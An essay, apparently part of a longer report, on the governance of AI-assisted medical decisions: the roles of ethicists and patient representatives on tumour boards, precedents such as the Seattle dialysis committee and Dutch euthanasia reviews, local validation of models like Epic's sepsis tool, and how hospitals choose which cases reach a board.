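A patient representative can make the board find out what a patient wants, but the patient speaks for himself and decides whether to accept treatment. The representative should know what tends to matter to people who live with a disease and what doctors tend to forget to ask them. The ethicist, who represents no one, should ask whether the board's reasons support its conclusion and whether it would accept the same reasons for the next patient.

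Boards could easily confuse the roles of ethicist, patient representative and patient. After listening to a representative, members may feel that they have heard from the patient, even though the representative has never met him. A patient who attends his own tumour board can't speak for others, since he is probably frightened and thinking about his own cancer. An ethicist who says that patients wouldn't want a treatment is guessing unless somebody has asked them.

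### What might they notice in an AI output?

In *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives*, Benda, Desai and colleagues (2026) interviewed health professionals, developers and 18 patients who were pregnant or had recently given birth. They showed the patients a mock-up of a tool that estimates a pregnant woman's risk of depression after the birth and recommends a mental health referral when the risk is above 30%. One patient assumed that treatment began at 75 or 80 and asked, "what about those people in the middle?" Although she had misread the scale, her question was still a good one, because the tool would recommend a referral for a woman at 31% but not for one at 29%.

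Benda and colleagues say that the 30% threshold gave the best balance between true and false positives. An ethicist could point out that choosing a threshold also involves a value judgment, because 30% makes sense only if failing to refer a woman who becomes depressed is a little over twice as bad as referring one who would have stayed well (70 to 30). The threshold is probably too high if a referral means a friendly phone call, but it could be too low if a referral might bring a visit from child protection officers.

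Several people in the study worried about that. One patient imagined the authorities coming to take her child because of her score. A board that looked only at a model's accuracy would miss this kind of harm.

A representative might also notice that a model leaves out an outcome that matters to patients. Many heart surgery models estimate the chance of dying in hospital or within 30 days. Some patients care at least as much about whether they will be able to live at home a year later, and a low risk of death doesn't mean they will. The representative can point this out, but the board still has to ask this patient whether that outcome matters to him.

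A third possibility is that the model works badly for some group. In *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, Benzinger, Epping and colleagues (2024) asked 400 German anaesthetists and internists about an imaginary program that predicts what patients who can't speak for themselves would have wanted. One respondent warned that it could discriminate against disabled people. The respondent wrote that healthy people often can't imagine living with a disability, while disabled people often report a good quality of life and want every available treatment.

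That respondent was a doctor, so clinicians can spot such problems without help. In the interviews about depression, the concern about biased data also came from health professionals, while patients worried more about stigma and consequences outside health care. Some of the professionals and developers also brought up child protection. Ethicists and representatives may therefore add more by having the time and the duty to raise problems than by seeing ones that no clinician could see.

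### Who decided, who advised and who reviewed?

Hospitals and governments have brought people other than clinicians into medical decisions many times, but they have given them very different powers.

| Precedent | Who joined the doctors | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle dialysis committee, 1960s | Six lay members, sitting with one surgeon | Decide who was treated |
| Dutch euthanasia review committees | A lawyer and an ethicist, sitting with one doctor | Review the doctor's conduct after the death |
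| Ethics consultation in American intensive care | Ethics consultants | Advise |
| German tumour boards with the patient present | The patient | Take part in the discussion, and sometimes in the decision |
| Dialysis programme in the Western Cape, South Africa | Laypeople, ethicists, lawyers and kidney patients, among others | Help write the selection criteria |

Only the Seattle committee gave lay members the power to choose between individual patients, and it is also the precedent with the worst reputation.

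### The Seattle dialysis committee

In 1960 Belding Scribner, a kidney specialist in Seattle, devised a tube that stayed in a patient's arm so that doctors could connect the patient to a dialysis machine repeatedly. This made permanent kidney failure, which had always been fatal, treatable. But the centre that opened in Seattle in January 1962 had three machines and room for about nine patients. *What Scribner Wrought* (Sanford, 2010) reports that the centre's founders thought doctors alone should not choose among the eligible patients and that the choice should reflect the community's views.

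The county medical society appointed a committee of a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon. Alexander (1962) described their work in *Life* magazine. The doctors gave the committee almost no guidance on how to choose. "We really dumped it on them," one doctor said later. The members discussed drawing lots but decided to consider each candidate's age, sex, marital status, dependants, income, net worth, education, occupation, emotional stability and future potential.

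Alexander reconstructed one meeting from the members' memories. The committee had two places to fill and five candidates. A housewife from Walla Walla had no money to move to Seattle. A chemist and an accountant had the best education. The surgeon saw a small businessman's active role in his church as a sign of moral strength. The labour leader argued that a widow with three children would find a new husband more easily than a very young widow with six. The committee chose the businessman and an aircraft worker with six children.

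Critics were appalled by the committee. Sanford quotes a 1967 law review article in which David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier accused it of judging people by a "middle-class suburban value system". They wrote that the Pacific Northwest was no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys. In University of Washington Magazine's *UW dialysis innovation remains a life-saving loophole*, Christopher Blagg, a doctor who later ran the centre, said people had criticised the members for choosing people like themselves. But he thought somebody had to choose, because there were so few machines and so little money.

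Seattle's experience does not prove that lay people are bad at choosing patients for dialysis. The *Harveian Oration 2025*, a lecture on the history of kidney medicine, calls Seattle an "unsatisfactory experiment" but also describes the views of Shaldon, a doctor at London's Royal Free Hospital. He thought the patients best suited to long-term dialysis were those with a stable marriage, their own home, private transport and sufficient income. Doctors in Seattle might well have made similar choices without the committee. At least the committee's criteria became public, so people could object to them.

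Its lay members were less successful at questioning what the doctors had already decided. Before the first meeting ended, two kidney specialists had recommended rejecting everyone over 45 and all children. They gave medical reasons, such as complications in older patients and uncertainty about whether a child could grow on the restricted diet. But they also thought it would be wrong to accept children and then have to turn away parents with children of their own. This last reason was a value judgement, although the age limit looked medical. The committee existed to make value judgements, but it seems to have accepted this one from the doctors. In 1964 the age limit excluded a 16-year-old girl who had perhaps four months to live. Scribner asked an engineering professor for help, and the professor built a home dialysis machine in three months.

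Most of the selection also took place before cases reached the committee. Alexander reports that only about one in 50 of the people dying of kidney disease was medically suitable. Blagg estimates that the committee accepted 60 of the 80 suitable cases it considered from 1962 to 1967. A patient representative on a modern board could be in the same position if software had already removed patients from the agenda.

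The committee also depended on case histories written by each candidate's own doctor, and Alexander wondered how the members could avoid favouring patients whose doctors wrote well. The housewife on the committee wished she could meet the candidates. The state official wanted a social worker, a vocational counsellor and a psychiatrist to investigate them. Alexander asked whether the committee would then be handing its responsibility to those three, and people now have much the same worry about AI output.

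The members knew the candidates only by number, and the candidates never learned the members' names. The minister said that if he ever met a man he had voted against, he would explain why. He was probably sincere, but nobody could ask him without knowing who he was, so the committee had great power without being accountable to the patients it rejected.

The committee also protected the doctors. The housewife called it a "buffer for the medical profession", and the surgeon said he slept better after its decisions than after his own. A board could likewise use an ethicist and a patient representative to make a decision look shared when the doctors or the software had mostly determined it.

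The committee became unnecessary after 1972, when Congress extended Medicare to people with kidney failure. South Africa still has to ration dialysis, and the Western Cape has tried a different method. According to *Use of the ‘Accountability for Reasonableness’ Approach to Improve Fairness*, laypeople, ethicists, lawyers and kidney patients helped doctors and managers draft guidelines, which the provincial government adopted. A committee uses medical and social factors to place each patient in one of three priority categories, and patients can appeal. The programme still considers social factors and turns people away, but the public can read the criteria in advance, and the lay participants helped write general rules instead of comparing individual patients.

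### The Dutch euthanasia review committees

In the Netherlands, doctors must report every case of euthanasia, and a committee then checks whether the doctor met the legal requirements. Each committee consists of a doctor, an ethicist and a lawyer, who chairs it. According to the Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie's *Jaarverslag 2025*, the committees' annual report, the committees had 54 members at the end of 2025. Government ministers appoint the members but may not influence their findings. The committees received 10,341 notifications that year and took an average of 37 days to handle each one.

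They found that the doctor had broken the requirements in seven cases, or about one in 1,500. In three, the doctor made mistakes when a procedure went wrong, such as not adequately checking that the patient was in a coma. In two, the doctor had not personally given the drugs. In another, no independent psychiatrist had assessed a patient with a mental disorder. In the last, the doctor was present when an independent colleague saw the patient.

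These were all breaches of procedure, and a lawyer or doctor could probably have found them without an ethicist. But the consultation rule has a moral basis, since patients may not speak freely about their wishes while the doctor who is to end their life is listening, and an ethicist may have helped the committees see why the rule matters. The figures can't show what the ethicists contributed, because no committee worked without one.

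The number of breaches may be low because Dutch doctors nearly always follow the rules, or because the committees have trouble detecting violations. Researchers at the US National Institutes of Health examined 33 cases from 2012 to 2016 in which committees had found a breach. According to BioEdge, a bioethics news site, they concluded that the committees struggled to judge whether doctors had applied the criteria correctly and depended on how openly doctors reported what they had done. Anyone who reviews a board's use of AI from the board's own records would face the same difficulty.

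The committees explain in *Notification of death by unnatural causes to pathologist* that a secretary with legal training first judges whether a case is straightforward and drafts the findings. The three members then review the draft, usually digitally if the case is straightforward. This saves much time with more than 10,000 cases a year, but the members see a proposed answer before they have formed their own. Boards that see an AI output first face the same risk.

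### Trials of ethics consultation

Ethics consultation is the only one of these precedents that researchers have tested in randomised trials. In the best-known trial, *Effect of Ethics Consultations on Nonbeneficial Life-Sustaining Treatments in the Intensive Care Setting* (2003), Schneiderman and colleagues studied 551 intensive care patients at seven American hospitals. Each patient's treatment involved some conflict over values, and the researchers offered a consultation in half of the cases. The consultants' advice was not binding on patients, families or doctors.

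Death rates were about the same in both groups. Among the patients who died in hospital, those in the consultation group spent about three fewer days there and nearly two fewer days on a ventilator. Most staff and families who took part in a consultation found it helpful. The consultations apparently helped people stop treatment that was only prolonging death, without causing more deaths.

A shorter stay is an improvement, though, only if the patient would not have wanted those three days. In a smaller trial from 2014, *Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU*, Andereck and colleagues automatically involved an ethicist once a patient had been in intensive care for five days, and found no significant reduction in the length of stay. Consultation may help more when people already disagree, which would be a reason for a board to call in an ethicist for disputed cases instead of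 having her sit through forty routine ones.

Doctors seem to want this kind of help. In the survey by Benzinger and colleagues, 81.8% of the doctors had access to clinical ethics support, and 59.3% of those had used it. Among those without access, 91.8% saw a need for it. The doctors were more sceptical of a program that would predict patients' wishes, though they were comparing a service many of them knew with a program that didn't exist. When asked about risks, 146 mentioned dehumanised decisions and 55 mentioned relying on the program too much.

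### Patients who attend their own tumour board

A few German hospitals invite patients to the meeting about their own case. *Health literacy and patient participation in multidisciplinary tumor conferences* surveyed 863 patients with newly diagnosed breast cancer at 43 centres and found that 6.8% had attended. *Patient participation in multidisciplinary tumor conferences* reports observations of boards at six centres discussing 317 patients with breast or gynaecological cancer, 95 of whom were present.

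Of the patients who attended, 89% had a chance to give their opinion, but only 61% took part in the decision. Most described the experience as positive and would recommend it, but some had bad experiences and regretted going. Hospitals had no guidance on how to involve patients, and each did it differently. These patients had agreed to attend, so others might find it harder to hear ten specialists discuss their chances of survival.

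The researchers were not studying AI, but a patient in the room could supply facts and preferences that no representative can. If a language model's summary had left out the 74-year-old man's heart attack, he could mention it. He could also say immediately whether a predicted benefit was worth the treatment to him. But members might be less willing to say in front of him that they doubted a number or disagreed with each other about his prospects. A board could get much of the benefit by having the host read him the summary before the meeting.

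### Objections to lay members

Patient representatives may not be typical of the patients they represent. Many American hospitals have patient and family advisory councils, whose members are the obvious candidates for a board's patient seats. In *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026) recruited 21 members of such councils at nine hospital sites in one network and interviewed 20 of them. Of the 21, 95% were white and 81% had at least a bachelor's degree. A hospital that filled its patient seats from a similar group would risk repeating what happened in Seattle.

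Choosing patient representatives at random would still often leave out smaller groups. If a group makes up 10% of a hospital's patients, the chance that at least one of two randomly chosen representatives belongs to it is 19%. With seven representatives, the chance is still only about 52%. A board therefore can't rely on its members to notice every group that a model serves badly. It needs error rates for each group, and a representative can help by insisting on seeing them, even for groups she doesn't belong to.

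Privileged and less privileged patients agree on some questions. The council members strongly rejected giving AI sole responsibility for treatment decisions (an average of 1.38 on a scale from 1 to 5) and wanted to know when doctors used it. *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools* surveyed 313 patients in an urban system that serves many people with little money or insurance. Of these patients, 92% stressed transparency and 82% stressed oversight by clinicians.

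Representatives may also defer to doctors. Stein and colleagues report that council members wanted the clinician to interpret the AI output and have the final say. That is reasonable to want from one's own doctor, but a representative who brings the same attitude to a board will rarely challenge anyone. The Seattle members had real power, yet they gratefully accepted the doctors' offer to sit in on their meetings. A chair could ask the representative to speak before the senior surgeon, and could let the representative postpone a non-urgent case if nobody knows what the patient wants. The right to postpone would probably help her more than an equal vote, since the clinicians will always outnumber her.

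Lack of training is also a fair objection. The council members rated their understanding of how AI models work at 3.00 out of 5, and of how developers build them at 2.71. A representative needs to know what a false alarm is and why a good average can hide poor results for one group. Like most surgeons, she doesn't need to know how to build a model. The patient who misread the depression scale shows that some training is necessary, but also that a person can ask a useful question without much of it. Too much training could even make a representative think like the staff.

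Confidentiality is harder to deal with. A lay member of a tumour board would hear intimate details about people who might be her neighbours. The Seattle committee removed names, but a board that hides everything identifiable may also hide the facts that make a patient unusual. A duty of confidentiality, like the one that binds members of the Dutch committees, would help. The board could also ask each patient for permission. One woman whom Benda and colleagues interviewed wanted to see her risk score alone, and she would probably refuse. The representative would then miss some of the most sensitive cases, but patients' privacy should come first in decisions about their own care.

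### Influence without liability

An ethicist can influence a decision about surgery without being licensed to practise medicine. Some ethicists are also doctors or nurses, and American ethics consultants can earn a voluntary certificate, but no regulator can stop someone from working as an ethicist. Suing an ethicist would be difficult because it isn't clear what a reasonably competent one would have advised about a close moral question. If an ethicist persuades a board not to operate and the patient dies, the doctors may have to defend the decision without the ethicist.

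This objection would be strong if ethicists decided treatment, but it is weaker if they examine reasons and leave medical predictions to people trained to make them. An ethicist can point out that the board is using a 20% risk of death as an automatic veto and has never explained why, but she shouldn't say that the surgeon has overestimated the risk. If the record shows what she argued and who accepted it, she has to answer for her argument, and the hospital can remove her if her advice is poor. This makes her accountable even if nobody could make her pay compensation. The hospital that employs her may be liable in any case.

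A patient representative has less influence and usually less protection, because she may be a volunteer without professional insurance. A hospital that asks her to sit on a board should promise to cover her legal costs.

### A seat on the board or on the tool review committee?

A cut-off is the same for every patient, so there is little sense in debating it forty times a week. An ethicist and several patient representatives could question it once, when the tool review committee decides whether to approve the model. They could also ask which outcome the model predicts and which groups the developers tested it on. The committee doesn't discuss individual patients, so confidentiality is mostly not a problem. This approach would be closer to the Western Cape's method than to Seattle's.

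It is less clear how many patients would want to take part in AI oversight. Those whom Benda and colleagues asked were interested but uncertain. Most knew little about how hospitals govern these systems and cared more about who would help them if a prediction was wrong or upsetting. Reluctance needn't disqualify anyone. John Darrah, the minister on the Seattle committee, told the Los Angeles Times for *Questions of Life and Death* that he had replied, "I do not choose to play God," before agreeing to come to one meeting.

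There seems to be no reliable figure for how many hospitals have patients on the committees that review AI tools, and neither Benda and colleagues nor Stein and colleagues counted these hospitals. Any future count should separate patients who can vote against buying a model from those on an advisory council that hears a presentation about AI once a year.

Some questions can't be settled in advance, such as what is fair between people competing for an organ. This is a good reason for an ethicist and a patient representative to attend a transplant committee's meetings. A tumour board could call them in when its members accept the model's estimate but disagree about what to do, or when nobody can say what the patient wants.

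None of the studies described here tested a panel of clinicians, ethicists and patient representatives on decisions that AI had influenced. Probably nobody has, since even experiments that give wrong AI advice to an ordinary clinical team are hard to find. An experiment on past cases could compare boards with and without ethicists and patient representatives as easily as it could compare boards to clinicians working alone. Researchers would use a model with a questionable cut-off and poor accuracy in one group of patients, then record who raised each problem and whether it changed the recommendation.

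## What must a hospital provide before a board can answer for its decisions?

An ethicist can question a model's cut-off, and a patient representative can ask how well the model works for a minority group, but the board can't answer them unless someone has measured the model's performance. The board can't do this itself because it discusses one patient at a time, and one patient's case is very little evidence of whether a model works.

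### What a board can't learn from its own cases

Suppose a model puts the risk of dying from lung surgery at 5% for a certain kind of patient. Over the years, the hospital begins operating on frailer people, in ways the model's inputs don't capture, and the true risk rises to 10%. This gradual loss of accuracy is called drift. When one of these patients dies, the death gives the board no reason to suspect the model, because the board already expected one death in twenty.

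If the model is still right, the hospital should see about five deaths in 100 operations. Ten or more would happen by chance only about 3% of the time, so ten deaths would be a good reason to suspect the model. But even if the risk has doubled, the chance of reaching ten is only 55%, and a board that sends two such patients a week to surgery needs about a year to reach 100 operations. Somebody has to count the operations and deaths throughout that time, including those of patients who went through other boards.

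Members also can't tell when the developer has recently changed the model. In the story of the garbled risk estimate, nothing on the screen showed a change.

The Epic Sepsis Model is a well-known example of what can happen when hospitals adopt a model without checking it on their own patients. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Many American hospitals use Epic's record-keeping software, and hundreds of them also used its model to warn staff about sepsis. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, while Epic's fact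 sheet gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later study of two emergency departments in Houston, cites research on admitted patients in which the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were correct. In 1,000 hospital stays, 70 of them with sepsis, a model with those rates would raise alerts for about 23 of the patients with sepsis and about 170 without it. A doctor on the ward would have noticed many false alarms, but would have had much more trouble noticing that the model had missed the other 47 sepsis cases, because nothing would have linked those cases to the missing alerts.

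In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explained that they and Epic disagreed about when sepsis begins. Epic had not made an arithmetic error. It relied on billing codes, which the researchers thought were imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The researchers also excluded alerts that came after a clinician had intervened, since a warning is of little use once treatment has started.

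Later studies mostly supported the researchers' findings. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined three studies of the sepsis model, whose cohorts totaled 922,754, and found an average AUC of 0.65. But results varied so much between sites that the average is of little use to any one hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Epic's model for predicting unplanned readmissions came much closer to the company's figure, at 0.70 against 0.73, so developers' figures aren't always far off.

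Epic has since developed a second version, which seems considerably better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems, where the AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Other hospitals tested the first version, so the comparison is approximate. Performance still varied a lot between institutions, and most alerts were still false, so the researchers advised every hospital that adopts the new version to validate it locally.

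### What the hospital has to supply

Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, uses the term "accountability vacuum" for a situation in which nobody has clearly been given duties such as validating, monitoring and correcting a model. To avoid this, a hospital can start from the questions that a patient or an investigator might ask the board.

| What the hospital supplies | The question it lets the board answer |
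|---|---|
| Local validation | How often has the model been right about patients at this hospital? |
| Results by patient group | Does it work for people like this patient? |
| Version records | Which version produced this number, and what has changed since the last test? |
| Incident reports | Has the model misled anyone recently? |
| Authority to suspend use | Who can stop it if we think it is broken? |

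A hospital still needs to validate an AI device locally after regulators have cleared it. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of all 1,357 AI devices the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 had a link to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission.

Results by group matter because a model's overall accuracy can hold steady while its accuracy for some patients falls. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that such a decline can occur in one hospital, one patient group or one generation of equipment. New scanners are therefore a reason to test the model again, even if the software has not changed.

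The same article recommends version control for every update, with documented approval and a way to restore the previous version. A research group at Sweden's Karolinska Institute has developed a scheme called AEGIS for approving updates. According to *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία*, an article on the Greek news site Newsbeast, AEGIS uses rules fixed in advance to approve each new version, approve it with conditions, send it for clinical review or reject it. A separate alarm can go off if the version already in use shows signs of trouble.

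A hospital also needs version records to find the patients affected by a fault. If an update introduces a fault into a risk model on 3 March and nobody notices until 20 March, the hospital has to identify everyone whose treatment a board discussed using that model between those dates. Some of them may not have started treatment yet. Finding them is much harder if the board's notes say only "risk model: 20%" and leave out the version number.

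Incident reports help only if somebody has to act on them. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, mentions 12 missed diagnoses of blood clots in the lung in which it remained unclear who was responsible. Boards should also report near misses, such as a summary that left out a heart attack the host happened to remember.

Suspending a model should be easier than restarting it. One named doctor on the tool review committee could suspend it the same day at any board's request, and the full committee could then decide whether to bring it back. Stopping a good model also harms patients, so the hospital should keep an older risk score ready for boards that lose the model shortly before a meeting.

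### Mayo Clinic's review board

Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, set up its Software as a Medical Device Review Board in 2022. *Embedding Internal Accountability Into Health Care Institutions* (Loufek, Vidal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the board works. The board never discusses an individual patient's treatment, so it is closer to a tool review committee than to a multidisciplinary board.

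The board reviews software that Mayo's staff have built. Most of its voting members are practising physicians, from fields including cardiology, radiology, neurology and laboratory medicine. Specialists in law, business operations, research and engineering also take part, along with people who have worked on regulation in the medical technology industry.

A team that wants a review first spends a few hours describing exactly what its product does and gathering evidence of quality controls. Most products turn out not to be medical devices under American law. Regulatory experts deal with these in about 30 minutes and pass their conclusion to the members. A product that may be a device gets a full review, which often takes about two weeks. The experts go back and forth with the team, and the members meet at least once, often asking for more information before they make recommendations. Loufek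 and colleagues report over 300 requests and over 150 reviews, about 15% of them full, but they put a question mark after each figure, so the numbers are rough at best.

Mayo's reviewers start grading a product that supports clinical decisions by applying four criteria from a 2016 federal law, which exempts software from regulation as a medical device if it meets all of them. The software must not analyse medical images or patterns in signals. It must display the sort of medical information that clinicians ordinarily discuss, which the reviewers test by asking whether one doctor could easily explain it to another in the hallway. It must support a professional's decision, not replace it. The professional must also be able to review the basis of any recommendation independently.

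By these criteria, software that ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a patient's cancer isn't a device if the oncologist can see the basis for the ranking. Software that gives a risk score for a particular disease is a device. The model that reads the 74-year-old's removed lung tissue would also be a device, because it analyses images.

If the law is unclear, the reviewers look at the FDA's guidance, then at products already on the market, and finally at a list of their own questions. A product counts as riskier if it gives a single specific answer or if clinicians will use it in a hurry, since both encourage automation bias. The reviewers also ask whether the users are specialists, who they assume are less likely to rely on the output. This is only partly right, because wrong suggestions often misled even the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment. (The FDA has issued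 new guidance since Loufek and colleagues wrote, so Mayo may now grade some products differently.)

Mayo's process is careful, but it mainly addresses a product's legal status, which doesn't show how accurate the product is for a particular group of patients, such as men over 70. The process also covers only software built at Mayo, so a model bought from Epic would have gone through other channels. The review board makes recommendations, and Loufek and colleagues don't identify anyone who can stop a tool. If a team ignored the board's advice, some other part of Mayo would presumably have to step in.

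Patients do not take part directly in the reviews, because the products are proprietary and the reviewers also consider business risks. Loufek and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the absence of nurses. Commercial secrecy seems a weak reason to exclude patients, since a patient representative could sign the same confidentiality agreement as the other participants.

### Can small hospitals afford it?

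In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published guidance on using AI in medical care. According to the law professor I. Glenn Cohen in Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?*, the guidance recommends that hospitals tell patients, when appropriate, that AI directly affects their care, and get their consent where relevant. It also recommends that they set up multidisciplinary AI committees and keep testing the AI for accuracy, errors, harm to patients and bias, more often where the risk is higher.

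The guidance was not a condition of accreditation when Cohen spoke, but he thought it might be a step towards a requirement. Many hospitals depend on the Joint Commission's accreditation to bill Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, so a requirement would be hard for them to ignore.

Cohen thinks the recommendations are good but many hospitals couldn't follow them. People at large hospital systems have told him that vetting one complex algorithm and the way staff will use it can cost $300,000 to $500,000. The estimate is second-hand, and simpler tools must cost less, but it shows why small hospitals would pay more per patient. If vetting costs $400,000, a hospital that uses the algorithm on 200 patients a year for five years pays $400 per patient, while a large system that uses it on 20,000 patients a year over the same period pays $4.

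Most American hospitals are small community hospitals. Cohen worries that only patients who live near a big academic centre would benefit from medical AI, even though places with few specialists may have the most to gain from it. Hussein, Zink and colleagues reviewed 22 frameworks for governing AI in health care and found that they often assume extensive resources.

More money wouldn't completely solve the problem, because small hospitals also have too few patients. In the lung surgery example, 100 operations gave only a 55% chance of noticing that the risk had doubled. If a hospital treats 100 patients a year and a tenth of them belong to a minority group, it will take ten years to see even 100 patients from that group, and the developer will have replaced the model several times by then.

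Small hospitals therefore need to pool their results. Under President Biden, the US government favoured "assurance labs", private organisations that would test algorithms to agreed standards on behalf of many hospitals. Cohen says the Trump administration accepts there is a problem but dislikes this solution. A lab could do much of the testing once, but each hospital would still have to check that its own data reach the model correctly and that its staff use the output as intended. Those checks would need far fewer patients. A hospital that can't make them shouldn't use the model to decide who gets surgery.

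### Who keeps watch after launch?

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026), a short article on a health AI website, reports that a review of 12 clinical AI studies found none that described a formal way for clinicians to oversee the system once it was in use. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors during development and testing.

Yesil neither names the review nor links to it, so readers can't check how the reviewers chose the 12 studies. Yesil also concludes that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent". That doesn't follow, because a hospital may have done monitoring that the study didn't report, especially if the study ended soon after launch.

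Evans (2026) reviewed 32 frameworks for developing or evaluating clinical decision support software, and none suggested involving clinicians in surveillance after the product reached the market. This is a gap in the advice hospitals receive, and some hospitals may do better than the advice. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, is less critical and describes oversight after launch as present but not fully specified.

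El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, found only a few studies of how clinical AI is monitored in live use, mostly from wealthy countries and weighted towards radiology. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, states that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated. That may well be true, since monitoring costs money and few rules require it, but nobody seems to have counted how many tools are re-evaluated. A board can at least ask its hospital when a tool was last tested, and give the tool's output little weight if the hospital doesn't know.

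### What a board's time costs

A hospital that supplies all of this must also find time for members to use it. Soukup and colleagues analysed 30 British cancer meetings that covered 822 cases, or about 27 per meeting. If such a meeting lasted three hours, each case would get less than seven minutes. With ten people in the room, that is more than an hour of staff time per case, not counting preparation.

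Spending five extra minutes on the AI output in every case would add more than two hours to the meeting and take up over 22 hours of staff time. If the host instead checked the output alone before the meeting, and only for the five patients whose treatment it could change, the check would take 25 minutes.

Checking an AI-written treatment plan takes much longer. If each took about 95 minutes, as Gemini's breast cancer plans did, 27 plans would take nearly 43 hours, or a full week's work to prepare for one meeting. Boards can't verify detailed plans for every patient, so a hospital that supplies them must either limit them to a few patients or accept that members will approve most of them unchecked. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* calls human oversight insufficient when clinicians lack the time to question outputs or receive too many recommendations.

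Doctors or patients sometimes don't follow a board's recommendation. At the thoracic board whose doctors followed 97% of its advice, this would happen about once in a meeting of 27 cases, so a coordinator could easily record the reason each time. If the surgeon abandoned the plan because the patient was much frailer than the board had believed, the board may have been relying on a bad summary or risk estimate, and the tool review committee should be told.

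### Which cases should go to a board?

A board can't discuss every decision that AI influences, so the hospital needs a rule for choosing which ones go to the board. Four considerations seem to matter most: whether the decision is hard to reverse, whether it uses up something scarce that another patient needs, whether reasonable people would disagree about the values involved, and how much the AI output influences the decision.

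Scarcity alone is enough to send a decision to a board, because the patient who loses out has no chance to refuse it. An irreversible decision should go to a board if it involves contested values or if the AI output could change it. Other decisions can stay with the treating clinician, and the hospital can check a sample of them later. This rule is a minimum for decisions that involve AI, so doctors would still send a board the cases they already send for medical reasons.

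| | Sepsis alert | Chemotherapy dose | Transplant listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to reverse? | Starting antibiotics isn't, but delay can kill | Usually not, as doctors can adjust the next dose | Yes, as a patient who is turned down may die |
| Scarce? | Rarely | Rarely | Always |
| Contested values? | Rarely | Sometimes | Often |
| Decision influence? | High if staff must act on every alert | High if software sets the dose | High if a score decides who is eligible |
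| Can it wait? | No | Usually for a few days | Usually |
| Who decides? | The clinician at the bedside | The oncologist and a pharmacist, with exceptions going to a board | A board |

The chemotherapy dose is the least obvious of these. Most doses follow a protocol, and if the first makes the patient too ill, the oncologist can reduce the second. But suppose the software predicts severe side effects for a woman with curable cancer and proposes halving her dose. If the lower dose fails, she may not have another chance at a cure. This decision is hard to reverse and the software's output could change it, so it should go to a board, which should also find out how she feels about the side effects.

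The clinicians in the knee experiment didn't realise that the AI had misled them, so a hospital should judge an AI system's influence on decisions by how the system works in practice, not by asking the treating doctor whether the output mattered.

### When there is no time for a meeting

A patient with sepsis can't wait for a weekly meeting, so the hospital has to decide in advance how staff should respond to an alert. A group that includes emergency doctors, nurses and infection specialists should agree on this before the alert is put into use. If only 12% of alerts are correct, as with the first Epic model, giving antibiotics after every alert means treating about eight patients for each one who has sepsis. With an alert like that, a nurse or doctor should examine the patient promptly and then decide what to do. Staff also need to know that the model misses two-thirds of cases, so that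 they don't assume a patient is safe because there was no alert.

The clinician answers for what she did at the bedside, and the people who wrote the protocol answer for its contents. A board or similar group can review a sample of cases within a few days. The sample must include patients who had sepsis without an alert, or the reviewers will repeat the ward doctor's mistake of seeing only the alerts.

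Some board decisions are urgent, such as whether to list a patient for transplant after sudden liver failure. The hospital could have a smaller group on call, perhaps a surgeon, a liver specialist and an ethicist, who could decide by telephone under the board's written criteria. The full board would review the decision at its next meeting, much as some ethics committees already do with consultations. It couldn't reverse a transplant, but it could change the criteria before the next emergency.

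Urgency is also a reason for stricter approval of tools beforehand. A doctor with ten minutes to decide can't call another hospital about an unexpected number from a tool, as a board with a week could, and has to trust the tool review committee's approval.

### Letting software choose the cases

An overloaded hospital might want AI to apply the selection rule, reading every record and sending only the difficult cases to the board. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients need a full discussion, and the software sends 300 to the board, including 90 of those 100. The board has 70% fewer cases, but ten patients who needed it never reach it, and they may well be the ones whose records are incomplete or unusual.

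Checking a random sample of the rejected cases is useful but won't reliably reveal the problem. If the board checks 5% of the 700, or 35 cases, it has only a 40% chance of finding any of the ten. For a nearly 90% chance, it would have to check 140, and almost a third of the 440 cases it discussed would then be ones the software had classified as routine.

Letting software add cases to the agenda is safer than also letting it remove them. If doctors refer patients as they do now and the software suggests others they overlooked, its mistakes take up some of the board's time but leave no patient worse off than before. The software could also propose the order of discussion, so that members reach the hardest cases before they are tired. The order matters because the quality of discussion fell in the second half of the British meetings. Proposing it therefore gives the software some influence,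 and the coordinator should be free to change it.

A hospital that can't discuss every referred case could let software shorten the list, as long as some patients always stay on it. Anyone competing for an organ should get a human discussion, and so should anyone whose doctor or nurse asks for one. Patients should be able to ask as well, so the hospital has to tell them when software has classified their case as routine.
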